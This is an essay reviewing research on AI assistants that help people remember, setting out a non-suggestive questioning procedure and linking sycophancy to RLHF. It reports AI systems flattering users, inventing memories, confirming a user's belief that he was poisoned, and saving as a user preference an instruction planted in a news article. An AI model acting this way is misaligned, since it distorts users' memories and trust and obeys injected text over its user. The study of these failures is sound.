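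*Tell Me What I Missed* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) is the robbery-video study by Shen, LC and others mentioned earlier. Its 28 participants watched a 36-second video, waited 15 minutes before writing, and answered questions about the video an hour after they finished writing. When GPT followed an eyewitness protocol, people's sense of how clearly they remembered the robbery matched their actual recall more closely than it did with the standard version. People who used the standard version also judged the intruder more harshly.

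With so few participants, either difference could easily change in a larger study. Everyone also had help from GPT, so the experiment can't show whether people would have remembered the robbery better without it. How people used the standard version may be more informative. Some asked it to coach them in recalling the event, while others asked it for details they might have missed, which can lead a model to add details of its own.

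## How people already use AI to remember

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often people ask AI assistants to help them remember. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Aaron Chatterji and colleagues sorted roughly a million ChatGPT conversations by topic. They had a category for relationships and personal reflection, which made up 1.9% of messages, but none for remembering, and a request for help remembering where a scarf was left could fall under several categories. The available evidence comes from prototypes, interviews with users and press reports, which show what can happen but not how often.

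### Interviewers that write a life story

*GUIDELLM* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot that interviews people about their lives and turns the conversations into chapters of an autobiography. Its topics, such as high points, losses and childhood memories, come from an established script called the Life Story Interview. As the user talks, a language model lists each event with its date, the people involved and a description, then looks for gaps to ask about. In one example, the chatbot points out that the user hasn't said much about their youth and asks what happened then. The question introduces no details, and most people would take it as an invitation to say more. But someone who remembers little of her childhood may take it as a hint that something is missing, and recovered-memory therapy often began with such a hint.

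Forty-five people at an American university talked about a happy childhood memory for eight minutes with GuideLLM and eight with GPT-4o. Of these participants, 53% said GuideLLM explored their memories better, and 42% said GPT-4o did. More people found GPT-4o comforting (40%, against 31% for GuideLLM). One participant said that GuideLLM's chapter "described in immense detail my exact experience". Eight minutes of chat provides little material for that much detail, and the writing prompt had asked for vivid descriptions and emotional impact, so the model may have supplied some of the detail. Nobody checked whether it had, and a participant who accepted plausible inventions might have praised the chapter just as warmly.

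In the accuracy test, GPT-4 played Barack Obama, the Australian writer Catherine Helen Spence and the fictional Jane Eyre. An event counted as correct if a model judged it relevant to what the simulated person had said. Between 68% and 73% of GuideLLM's events passed, so more than a quarter failed even this loose test.

Talaei, Hippler and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent such additions in *StorySage* after users of their prototype noticed invented material in their autobiographies. They told the writing model to use only what the user had said and to link its sentences to stored memories, and they let users edit each draft. In tests with simulated users, 98–99% of the claims in the autobiographies matched the users' answers. Another 28 people then tried StorySage and rated the experience.

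This measure can show whether the writer added anything, but not whether the interviewer did. If StorySage asked a user about a taxi and she then talked about one, the taxi would count as her own memory. In the paper's example, a man says that his mother introduced him to his first instrument. StorySage recalls that it was a piano and asks whether his mother taught him or he took lessons. That is an option-posing question, and he may have learned some other way.

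*Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (Renze, 2026) shows how much a model can invent when it has little information. Renze had used ChatGPT to draft a book of 366 short first-person stories about her life, giving it a template, two sample entries and a quotation for each day. An AI auditor then compared each story with her memoirs, talks and other records. It found support for only 12 stories and evidence against 19. The rest may include true events that nobody wrote down, so these counts don't give an error rate, and they come from only one person's book.

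The most common problem was an invented scene in a real setting, such as a company where Renze had worked. Some inventions recurred, including children she doesn't have and a car accident in adulthood. She had been in a serious accident as a teenager, which made the false version believable. In a later test on 60 of the days, GPT-5.4 produced no supported stories from the original instructions alone, but it produced ten when it also received excerpts from her records and an instruction to admit what it didn't know. AI raters judged these results too, but separate raters agreed closely on which stories from the original book had support.

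### Cues and records

*MemoCue* turns a request for help remembering into a question meant to trigger the memory. In one example, someone is trying to recall what two people admired on a walk around a farm. One question is about scents "like the smell of fresh hay", and another is about structures such as an old barn or a silo. The request mentions none of these, so the questions introduce new details.

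The way MemoCue's developers trained and scored it may encourage this. During training, the system tries out questions on a simulated user and earns a reward when the reply is close to the known answer. It also earns a reward when the reply mentions more kinds of detail, such as people, places and times, whether or not those details are right. The final score is then:

score = accuracy of the reply ÷ (1 + 0.3 × similarity between MemoCue's question and the user's)

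The division discourages MemoCue from merely repeating the request, but it can also penalize a good cued invitation, which deliberately reuses the person's own words. If two questions lead to equally accurate replies and their similarities to the user's words are 0.9 and 0.3, the first scores about 14% lower.

Some of MemoCue's questions carry a different risk. When a user asks when she took her medication, MemoCue asks what time she usually takes it. Her answer will describe a typical day, and if she missed today's dose she may wrongly conclude that she took it. Nine people compared MemoCue's responses with those of other models and preferred them to GPT-4's 83% of the time, but they were judging the wording. The developers have not yet tested whether MemoCue helps real people remember.

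*Remini* (2025) guides two people who are close to each other through happy memories. Its instructions tell the model to ask for details such as people, places, things and times, but the model could still introduce a false detail in its questions. If the second person was at the remembered event, they can also object to a wrong detail.

*REMORA* records conversations with consent, transcribes them, and stores a short summary of anything the user may need later, along with the original words. When the user asks a question, it must answer from these records or decline, so it doesn't use cues. It shortens its answers but shows which conversation each one came from, so the user can check the source.

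The record itself can be wrong. In the developers' tests, the transcription software had an error rate of 5.7% on clear read speech and 10% when they added a slight echo, like that of an ordinary room. Nearly all the errors were wrong words rather than missing ones. A wrong dose or name is harder to notice than a gap because it looks normal, and REMORA would quote it with a source attached.

The system also hasn't been shown to decline reliably when its records don't contain the answer. Ten people with memory difficulties tried it, and each session included a question about something it had never recorded, but the paper doesn't report how often it correctly declined to answer. Its search has no minimum standard for a match, so it can return irrelevant records, and the language model has to detect that they don't answer the question.

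Where a record exists, relying on it seems safer than offering cues. The user can check a doubtful summary against the original words, but if an assistant suggests a detail, such as a barn, it may alter the memory she would use to check it. REMORA can't help with anything that happened before she installed it, though. People who want to recall their childhoods have to rely on cues, and they seldom have a record that could expose a false one.

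### Chatbots that imitate the dead

Some people use AI to remember someone who has died. For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had spent at least a month talking to a chatbot that imitated a dead person, usually a relative. Users gave the chatbot memories, typical phrases and sometimes voice recordings, and corrected it when it sounded wrong.

They also chose what to leave out. One woman left out anything that might shame her family. Another said she was gradually forgetting her father's stern side because she didn't want him to be like that. A third said that talking to her AI grandmother had strengthened memories that used to be vague. She may have remembered more, but a chatbot that keeps repeating the same few happy stories could produce the same feeling.

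These chatbots also invent memories. One participant showed her AI grandmother an old photograph. It replied that the day had been windy and that, when her grandmother told her to wear her scarf, she had wrapped it around her grandmother's neck instead. She couldn't remember this and wondered, "Does this memory actually exist and I just forgot", or had the chatbot made it up?

The chatbot speaks as though it were the grandmother, who may well have been there on the day of the photograph. To admit that it doesn't know, it would have to drop the role the user wants it to play. The grandmother may also have been the only person who could have corrected the story, and she has died.

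When such mistakes were obvious, they reminded some users that they were talking to software. But one man attributed his AI uncle's mistakes to the uncle's age, which made the imitation more convincing. Li and Lan interviewed people but didn't test their memories, so they can't say how many had acquired false ones. The woman with the photograph was still rightly asking where the story came from, but nobody knows what she will remember in a year.

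### What assistants write down about users

Many assistants keep notes about a user and use them in later conversations. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, tested what five models write in these notes. During a chat about something else, such as setting up a television, the user remarked that they got anxious and were hopeless with numbers and forms. Three models recorded this every time, GPT-6 Luna 99% of the time and Claude Haiku 5.5 78% of the time. Without the remark, notes like this appeared at most 5% of the time. One of GPT-6 Luna's notes turned the passing remark into a lasting description of the person, beginning: "The user gets anxious easily and finds numbers and forms difficult".

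The user had said something close to what the notes recorded, so these figures show how readily models keep a remark, not how often they distort one. The study also found that some models saved preferences the user had never expressed, so a note about a user is not proof that the user said it. In this part of the study, the user asked for a summary of a news article containing a line addressed to AI assistants, which claimed that the user wanted very short answers without warnings. Two of the five models saved this as the user's preference every time, while Claude Haiku 5.5 never did.

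Cahyono tested traits and preferences, not memories of past events, but it is reasonable to infer that the same could happen to a hesitant memory. Suppose a woman writes, "Someone used to lock us out of the house when we were little. I think it was my uncle." The assistant saves the note "Uncle locked user out of the house as a child." Months later she asks for help planning a family party, and it replies, "Since your uncle used to lock you out, you may want to seat him at another table," as if she had stated her guess as a fact.

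Nothing in the descriptions of these systems suggests that they store how sure the user was. GuideLLM asks for an event's date, topic, people and description, and the examples of what StorySage records are dates, places and people. GuideLLM also begins each new session from a summary of the earlier ones, and a user's "I think" could also be lost in that summary. REMORA has no field for doubt either, but it keeps the speaker's exact words, so anyone who checks them will find the "I think".

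### When a chatbot confirms a false past

Most press reports of delusions reinforced by chatbots concern great discoveries, secret missions or conscious machines, but a few involve the person's own past. In May 2025, Rolling Stone reported a woman's account of her former husband, who believed that AI had helped him recover a repressed memory of a babysitter trying to drown him as a toddler. Adults rarely remember anything from that age, so the memory is doubtful. But the report gives only her side and no transcript, so we can't tell whether he or the chatbot first mentioned the babysitter.

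The Wall Street Journal had access to more of the conversation in the case of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself in August 2025. He had told ChatGPT that his mother and a friend had tried to poison him by putting a drug in his car's air vents. ChatGPT replied that it believed him, which was confirming feedback about a past event. Soelberg raised the accusation himself, so the exchange shows that ChatGPT endorsed his belief but doesn't show that it created it.

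Jared Moore and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically, and found delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages. Because the researchers chose people who reported harm, that percentage can't be generalised to ordinary users. Chat logs also can't show whether someone's memory of an earlier event has changed unless they described the event before the chatbot became involved.

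People usually say that an AI system hallucinates when it gives a false answer. In *Hallucinating with AI*, published in Philosophy & Technology in 2026, the philosopher Lucy Osler argues that people who routinely rely on AI to think, remember and tell their own stories can also hallucinate with it. Her argument draws on the theory of distributed cognition, which holds that thinking can be spread across a person and their tools. On this view, if someone remembers with the help of a notebook, an error in the notebook becomes an error in their remembering.

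On this view, an AI can introduce an error, or it can affirm and elaborate on a false belief the person already holds. A notebook can do only the first. Osler argues that a chatbot is especially persuasive because it works both as a tool for thinking and as something like another person who shares the user's view. Her main example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021, intending to kill the Queen. He had told his AI companion that he was an assassin, and it had responded with admiration. The exchange concerned his identity and plans, so it doesn't show that AI can change what someone remembers.

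The evidence on memory supports parts of Osler's account. The AI grandmother introduced a new story in the voice of someone the user loved, and ChatGPT affirmed Soelberg's own story. In Chan and colleagues' robbery experiment, a chatbot that commented on people's answers produced more false memories than one that only asked questions, as Osler would expect if a chatbot's social side matters.

But AI can also mislead people who don't rely on it routinely. In the road-sign experiment, reading a single summary was enough, and the ordinary misinformation effect explains that result without distributed cognition. Users aren't always drawn in, either. Some of those Li and Lan interviewed deliberately kept their distance from the chatbot. Osler's account is most useful for explaining errors that pass back and forth between user and assistant, as when a user guesses, the assistant saves the guess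 as a fact, and the user later takes the note as confirmation. To test whether this happens, researchers would need to compare people's accounts of past events from before they began using an assistant with what they remember after months of talking to it.

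## How an assistant should respond to requests for help remembering

Nobody has tested a full procedure for an assistant that helps adults remember their own lives, but research has produced most of the parts. The cognitive interview includes ways to bring a memory back, the NICHD protocol gives an order for the questions, and the misinformation experiments show what to leave out. The sequence below combines them. The evidence for it comes mostly from children and from people who watched short films, so it is a sensible default that better trials may change.

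### A sequence of conduct

Suppose the woman writes that she last had her scarf at a friend's dinner on Saturday and wants help working out where it went.

The assistant should start by asking for free recall: "Tell me everything you remember about the evening, in any order, including things that seem unimportant." Open prompts get the longest and most accurate answers, and no later question can affect what the user has already written. Sun and colleagues recommend directive questions only when open ones can't get the information, and option-posing questions only when directive ones also fail. If the user's first reply is a single sentence, "What happened next?" is a better follow-up than a list of questions.

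In the same message, the assistant should tell her that "I don't know" is a fine answer. Participants in the summer-camp experiment invented injuries when an interviewer insisted on an answer, and a chat assistant can seem to insist just by asking again. If she writes "maybe" or "I suppose", it should remind her that she can say she doesn't know.

When she runs out of things to say, the assistant can offer context reinstatement in her own terms: "You mentioned talking in the kitchen. If you like, think yourself back there and tell me the first few words that come to mind." In the shop-robbery experiment, cues that people chose themselves worked at least as well as an interviewer's instructions. The assistant should keep this step optional, since mental imagery doesn't suit everyone, and skip it if she has no memory of the event to return to.

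The assistant then gives cued invitations, one per message, in the order she raised the topics, such as "You said you went home at about eleven. Tell me more about leaving."

The assistant should save option-posing questions for the end and let the user say they aren't sure, as in "Were you wearing the scarf when you left, or not, or aren't you sure?" The question still makes the user picture the scarf, but they can reject the suggestion without seeming unhelpful. If they pick an answer, the assistant should follow it with an open prompt, as in the NICHD protocol.

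A summary should contain only what the user said, including any doubts. If the user wrote "I think I hung my coat in the hall", the summary should keep the "I think". The assistant can then ask, "Is there anything here that you didn't tell me?" This prompts the user to look for errors, whereas "Does that sound right?" invites agreement. Looking for errors protected people from being misled by a false police report they had read.

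The assistant should neither confirm nor deny what the woman remembers at any point in the conversation. "That makes sense" is confirming feedback, and "You probably just walked" is a suggestion. Sympathetic remarks can also add facts. Sun and colleagues list "That must have hurt" among their examples of suggestive questions, although it is kind and isn't phrased as a question. Similarly, "You must have been exhausted by then" tells the woman how she felt at eleven o'clock, which could lead her to infer that she took a taxi.

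The assistant should also point her to evidence that doesn't depend on her memory, such as a card payment, a message she sent on the way home, or her friend's account. If the accuracy of her own account matters, she should write it down before checking any of these, because once she has read a taxi receipt she can't easily tell whether she remembers the ride. If she only wants her scarf back, she should look at the receipt straight away.

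Finally, the assistant should support her without favoring any particular answer, for example by thanking her for going through the evening carefully, whatever she has remembered.

She doesn't need to go through every step. For a scarf, one open question and a call to the friend may be enough.

### Four requests

A man writes that he can't find his passport, last used it coming home from Lisbon in June, and flies on Friday. A suggestive reply would be: "You probably put it back in the drawer with your other documents when you unpacked. Do you remember doing that?" He may well remember doing that after a different trip and confuse the two. If the drawer is empty, he may decide that someone has stolen the passport and report it, and the authorities may cancel it even though it is still in his jacket.

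A better reply would be: "Tell me what you remember about getting home from Lisbon, and about any time you've handled the passport since. Gaps are fine. Meanwhile, it's worth searching the bag you travelled with, your coat pockets and the drawer where you keep documents, whether or not you remember using them. As you fly on Friday, I'd also check today how long an urgent replacement takes."

If the assistant tells a man looking for his passport, "You probably put it back in the drawer," it is making a claim about what he did in June. If it suggests searching the drawer instead, he doesn't have to remember anything, and he will know within a minute whether the passport is there. The assistant can therefore guess freely, as long as it offers its guesses as places to search.

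The second request comes from a woman whose boyfriend claims she told him last month that she had never wanted to move to their city. She doesn't think she said it, asks for help remembering, and adds that he always twists things. A suggestive reply would be, "It sounds as though he's rewriting history again. When he started accusing you, did you feel you had to defend yourself?" The assistant would be taking her side without evidence, and "accusing" and "defend" imply a confrontation she hasn't described.

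The assistant could instead write: "I wasn't there, so I can't tell you which of you is right. How did the conversation start, and what do you remember each of you saying? It would help to know if you remember the sense but not the words." Once she has answered, it could add: "Messages from that day might help, but I suggest finishing your own version before you read them. The two of you could remember it differently without either of you lying. Do you need to settle the exact words, or does it matter more that he knows how you feel about the city now?" The last question offers her two options, but they concern what she wants today and can't alter her memory of last month.

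A model is especially likely to go wrong when the subject is a relationship. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, reported sycophantic behaviour in 25% of conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, the only other subject that stood out. The boyfriend also remembers the argument, and he may have an assistant of his own. If each person's chatbot agrees with them, both could become more certain of accounts that contradict each other.

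In the third request, a man wants to record his grandmother's childhood in a fishing village. He will type what she says, and he asks the assistant to suggest questions and write the story. A suggestive reply would be: "What a wonderful childhood that must have been! Did she help her father mend the nets? Could she smell the tar when the boats came in at dawn?" The grandmother may say yes to the nets out of politeness, or because children in fishing villages generally helped with them, and her grandson may also type yes on her behalf.

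A better reply would be, "You could ask her to tell you about the village in her own way, and type it in her words if you can. I'll suggest questions about the things she brings up. An old photograph might help her get started. In the written version I'll use only what she told you, and I'll put any historical background in separate notes so your family can tell them apart."

Accuracy matters here because the finished text may outlive everyone who could correct it. Her great-grandchildren will read about the nets as family history. If her brother remembers the village differently, the assistant can include both versions. If the family wants a livelier book with invented scenes, the assistant can write one, as long as the cover says that some scenes are invented.

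In the fourth and hardest request, a woman writes, "I've always felt sick near my uncle's old house, and I hardly remember anything before I was nine. Does that mean something happened to me there?"

One harmful reply would be: "I'm so sorry. Feeling sick and having gaps in your memory are classic signs of trauma. When you think of the house, which room feels worst?" This repeats the reasoning of recovered-memory therapy and asks her about a room she doesn't remember. Another harmful reply would be: "That's very unlikely. Hardly anyone remembers much from that age, and memories of abuse that come up later are usually false. Perhaps the house just smelled damp." This sounds more sensible, but it also gives a verdict and introduces a detail, the damp. It also claims more about late memories than the evidence supports, since researchers have corroborated some memories of abuse that people had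 forgotten for years.

The assistant could reply:

"I'm sorry you've had this feeling for so long. I can't tell you whether something happened, and the feeling and the gaps in your memory aren't enough to know. Plenty of people with safe childhoods remember little from before nine, and so do some people who suffered abuse. You can get help with how you feel now without having an answer. I'd avoid trying to picture what might have happened, because imagined scenes can come to feel like memories. A good therapist can work on the feeling without assuming a cause, and you can ask beforehand whether they use hypnosis or guided imagery to look for memories. If something comes back to you on its own, you could write it down with the date. If you're worried about someone's safety now, you can ask for help even without a clear memory."

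*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), a document Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, covers a similar problem. Someone whose pet has died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude shouldn't necessarily reply that nothing could have saved the pet, but it can point out that hindsight gives a clarity nobody had at the time, and that the person's grief shows how much they cared. The woman's question is harder because the assistant doesn't know the facts, but it can also choose things to say that are both true and kind.

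Askell and Carlsmith also worry about a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when people discuss emotional topics. A model trained to follow this rule even when it doesn't serve the person might learn to care more about covering itself than about meeting the person's needs. The reply above recommends a therapist, but it also gives the woman useful guidance on what to ask one.

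The same three tests apply to the dismissive reply and the one that suggests abuse. Did the assistant supply an explanation the woman hadn't mentioned? Did it claim to know what happened? Would she have to change her account to keep its approval? Both harmful replies fail the first two tests. A woman who has read that such memories are usually false may well keep quiet if she later remembers something.

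She may next ask what "body memories" of abuse feel like. Askell and Carlsmith allow Claude to explain what a tarot card means without judging tarot, because everyone understands the framework, but they ask for more care where harm is possible, as with alternative medicine. A list of body memories could harm her, because she could match her own sensations to it. The assistant should first explain that no such list can distinguish abuse from other causes.

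Unlike this woman, a user who has always remembered being abused hasn't asked whether it happened, so a lecture on the fallibility of memory would be irrelevant and cruel. The assistant should respond to whatever she came for.

### Special cases

Someone who may have to testify about an event should write down her account before discussing it with an assistant. If a user describes a road accident, a crime or an argument that could lead to a formal complaint, the assistant should stop asking about the event and explain how to make a record. The user should write alone, in her own words, mark what she is unsure of and what other people have told her, add the date and time, and keep the original unchanged. The Self-Administered Interview serves a similar purpose. The assistant shouldn't polish the account, even if she asks, because smoother wording may make it sound more certain. If they have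 already discussed the event, she should keep the whole chat as a record of who mentioned each detail first.

A child may tell an assistant about abuse before telling anyone else. Sun and colleagues cite a study of 57 abused children aged three to seven, of whom more than 10% first told a kindergarten teacher and only 2.6% a police investigator or psychologist. An assistant shouldn't investigate or promise to keep a secret. It can let the child talk, say "Tell me more about that" if the meaning is unclear, and thank the child for talking, whatever the child says. It should then help the child reach a helpline or a trusted adult. The child should choose the adult, because one the assistant suggests, such as the child's father, could be the abuser.

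Parents may ask an assistant how to question a child. They need the same advice, because adults often ask children closed questions in everyday conversation. It is enough to ask one open question, write down the child's exact words, and call a professional. Pressure can lead children to make false admissions as well as false accusations. Tamm and colleagues cite an experiment in which suggestive praise and similar techniques led children to falsely admit helping to steal a toy.

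The assistant should often supply the answer for a person with dementia, though it should not do so for the woman with the scarf. According to *REMORA*, dementia affected an estimated 57 million people in 2019 and is forecast to affect 153 million by 2050. Memory for recent conversations fades earliest, but people keep more of their ability to act on a detail once someone supplies it. "Your appointment is at three today. Your daughter told you at breakfast" is more useful than asking the person to recall breakfast, which may feel like a test. The answer must come from a record. *REMORA* calls an invention about someone's own past "a corrupted memory", because they would have to check it with the memory that is failing. If nobody recorded whether the person took their tablet, the assistant should say so and suggest that they check the pill box or ask their carer. When they reminisce and get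 a harmless fact wrong, the assistant need not correct them, and doing so could prompt a second error.

When a user explicitly asks the assistant to guess, guessing isn't dishonest. Askell and Carlsmith distinguish sincere assertions from performative ones, which both sides know don't express the speaker's own view, and they count brainstorming as performative. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes truthfulness as a default that only an explicit instruction can override. But labeling a guess as a guess may not stop it from distorting the user's memory, just as the "AI" label didn't reliably protect people in the road-sign experiment. The assistant should therefore ask for the user's own account first, offer several different guesses instead of one vivid scene, and keep the guesses out of its stored notes. If the user asks what an uncle did thirty years ago, the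 assistant should decline to guess and explain that it would be making the answer up.

Diaries and photographs let an assistant give specific cues without inventing them. *REMORA* cites earlier work with SenseCam, a device that took pictures automatically, in which the pictures were effective cues for people with memory impairments who later looked through them. An assistant should quote a diary with its date and describe only what a photograph shows. "You're standing next to a man in a boat" is a description, but "You look so happy with your father" may be wrong about both the feeling and the man. The assistant can then ask an open question, such as "What does this bring back?" A diary can also be wrong, and a missing entry isn't evidence that nothing happened that day. The user should be able to correct or delete whatever the assistant stores from these records. Deleting a record should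 also delete everything the system derived from it, as *REMORA* requires, because a mistaken note could otherwise survive in a summary.

### Objections

Forensic standards are mostly too strict for reminiscence. Two sisters remembering a holiday don't want an interview, and getting the year wrong would have no legal consequences. In conversations like theirs, the assistant can drop the ordered questions and most of the reminders about gaps. It should still not add events of its own, because it wasn't there and would only be guessing.

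Others may object that neutrality feels cold, and that someone who describes abuse will hear "I can't know" as "I don't believe you". There is some reason for this worry, since the meta-analysis of interviewer support that Tamm and colleagues cite lists being formal and distant among the behaviours to avoid. An assistant can be warm towards the person while staying neutral about the event. But some warm phrases imply that the speaker expects a disclosure. Tamm and colleagues suspect this of "It's really important that you tell me if something is happening to you", which comes from the Revised Protocol. An assistant that writes "You can tell me what he did" goes further, because it assumes that he did something.

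A related criticism is that an assistant that stays neutral is dodging the question. Askell and Carlsmith call it "epistemic cowardice" to give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy or placate people. "There are many perspectives on this" would be such an answer. "I wasn't there, and nothing you've told me can settle it" is precise and states all the assistant knows. But a woman whose family didn't believe her may need to hear "I believe you", and an assistant that keeps to this sequence won't say that about an event it knows nothing about. "I'm taking what you've told me seriously" is honest, but it won't be enough for some people. Researchers could find out how many by asking people with such experiences to read both replies.

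A third objection is that adults may take risks with their own memories, so a woman who wants a vivid reconstruction of her tenth birthday is entitled to one. Askell and Carlsmith likewise want Claude to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview. The assistant should generally provide the reconstruction, after telling her once that the invented parts may later feel like memories. She needs to know this before she decides because she can't choose whether it happens. The argument is weaker when a memory involves someone else, since a false memory of what her uncle did at the party puts him at risk too.

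The most serious objection is that cues help recall, so an assistant that won't supply them will leave some true memories unfound. Encoding specificity predicts this, and open questions do sometimes miss real events. An assistant can partly address the problem by prompting with the person's own words, photographs and diaries, without adding content of its own. But sometimes only a stranger's lucky guess, say about a barn, would have helped the person remember an afternoon, and an assistant that never guesses will miss that memory. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do.

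### How strict to be

The cost of a suggestion depends on more than how often people accept it:

expected harm = chance the suggestion is wrong × chance the user adopts it × chance nobody catches the mistake × harm the mistake does

Suppose, as before, that half of an assistant's suggestions are wrong and users adopt 30% of the wrong ones. Users looking for a lost passport might catch nine in ten of these mistakes when they check, so 1.5% of all suggestions would leave a lasting error. Users trying to remember their childhood might catch only one in ten, and the figure would be 13.5%. These numbers are invented, but they show that users' ability to check suggestions can matter as much as how hard they are to mislead. A suggestion is worth making if the chance that it brings back something true, multiplied by the value of that memory, is greater than the expected harm.

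| | The user can check the answer | The user can't check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake costs little | A lost passport: offer guesses freely, as places to search | A grandmother's village: chat freely, but add no events and label any background |
| A mistake could do serious harm | Whether she took today's tablet: go to the record first and don't guess | Suspected abuse, or evidence for a court: ask open questions or none, and don't guess even on request |

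The argument about moving to the city falls somewhere in the middle, because messages may settle part of it and a mistake could damage the relationship but probably not destroy it.

An assistant often can't tell how high the stakes are, and they can change. An argument at work may become a complaint a month later. When the stakes are unclear, it makes sense to begin with an open question and hold back any guesses, which adds at most one message for the user. But being too strict can let users down, as when an assistant lectures a man about false memories three days before his flight. Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should never see an unhelpful response as automatically safe.

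They generally prefer good judgement to fixed rules, but think rules make most sense when mistakes are so serious that people need to be able to predict and check what a model does. By that reasoning, the bottom row of the table would call for firm rules and the top row for judgement.

### What developers have published

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents on how their models should behave. Neither company appears to have published a rule about questions that could change what a user remembers, though several of their rules come close.

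Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to be "calibrated", conveying no more and no less confidence than it has. They ask it to engage critically with speculative ideas instead of offering sycophantic "empty validation", which would rule out calling a recovered detail a breakthrough. They also address leading people by prohibiting attempts to create false impressions, including through selective emphasis or misleading implication, and by asking Claude to respect users' right to reach conclusions through their own reasoning.

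The honesty rules might not prevent an assistant from asking a leading question about a taxi. They apply to sincere assertions, and a question asserts nothing. They also prohibit *trying* to mislead, but an assistant that asks about a taxi is trying to help. One could argue that "When you were in the taxi" conveys confidence that there was a taxi, and so breaks the rule on calibration. But a model would have to infer this, and GPT-4 asked simulated children leading questions even when its instructions prohibited them.

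According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec made "Don't be sycophantic" a user-level rule and "Express uncertainty" only a guideline. OpenAI explained in March 2026 that users can override a user-level default only by explicit instruction, whereas context alone can shift a guideline. So a user who reminisced confidently could lead the model to stop expressing uncertainty without asking it to.

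OpenAI reorganised the Spec in October 2026 around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says this value includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. The new version's discussion of memories is mainly about the assistant's own. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes a new section on how models should handle stored memories, earlier conversations and context from tools. According to Newsroom America, the section is meant to help the model understand people's intentions and preferences.

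One part of that guidance would be a poor fit for remembering. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, summarises it as telling the model to use what it knows about a user without overgeneralising, and to work the information in "silently or naturally" where possible. That is considerate when the assistant knows that someone is vegetarian. But if it silently used a note about taxis when the woman asked about Saturday, she wouldn't know where the detail of the taxi came from. When users ask about their past, the assistant should always name its source.

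Mowshowitz quotes a passage from the same version that is a better guide. Its example is a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model may help the user reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made. The same principle could apply to memory, so that an assistant wouldn't treat its prediction of what probably happened on Saturday as something the user already remembers.

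Either company could close the gap with one sentence: unless the user asks for a guess, the model should not state or presuppose a fact about the user's past that didn't come from the user or a record. The Spec already illustrates its rules with pairs of compliant and non-compliant replies to the same request, and the lost passport would make a suitable pair. But a written rule wouldn't be enough to change how models behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, and Askell and Carlsmith that Claude may not always live up to the constitution.

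## Training and testing for non-suggestive behaviour

Developers have to train a model to follow such a rule. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual steps. The company takes a model that has learned from a large body of text and trains it on ideal replies written by people or other models. It then has the model answer many prompts, scores the answers, and makes high-scoring ones more likely. The scores reflect factors such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users.

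### Why approval rewards suggestion

In April 2025, OpenAI trained an update of GPT-4o partly on a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it after three days. The company believes that this score and other changes weakened the influence of the main training score, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the launch, a small group of users had tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went with the users' reaction.

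Experiments have also found that people prefer sycophantic models. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who used the sycophantic model rated its replies about 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They were also more convinced that they had been in the right.

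Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4 mini that differed only in their instructions. When a user kept pushing for a wrong answer to a factual question, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, while the version with no special instructions was right 59.6% of the time. Yet people who discussed policies or drafted emails with the accuracy-first version found it less respectful and less satisfying than the others. The two versions told to be sycophantic did not score reliably higher than the one with no special instructions, so an ordinary assistant may already be about as agreeable as users want.

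In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people rated neutral or mildly affirming replies higher than critical ones, but their ratings fell when the validation became excessive. Users' approval might therefore discourage an assistant from calling every recovered detail a breakthrough. It would probably not discourage "that's a really useful detail", which is mild but still confirming feedback.

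Approval is an even poorer guide when the assistant is helping someone remember. Someone who asks for help with a spreadsheet soon finds out whether the formula works, but the woman with the scarf can't check a vivid account of her Saturday evening against what happened. If the taxi the assistant mentioned becomes part of her memory, she may even rate the question highly because it seemed to bring the journey back. Nobody appears to have measured this, but the experiments on suggestion make it likely.

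Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically how a slight preference among raters can grow during training. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first train a reward model to predict which of two replies people will prefer, commonly with this formula:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

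They then train the assistant to earn more reward without straying too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the new probability of each reply is proportional to:

original probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β measures how strongly training favours replies with higher reward. Suppose the woman types "maybe the back seat of the taxi?" and the assistant can reply only "That's a really useful detail" or "Tell me more about the journey home." Before training, it gives the first reply 30% of the time. If raters prefer that reply in 60% of comparisons, its reward is higher by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41. With β = 1, the trained assistant gives the first reply 39% of the time, and with β = 4, 68% of the time.

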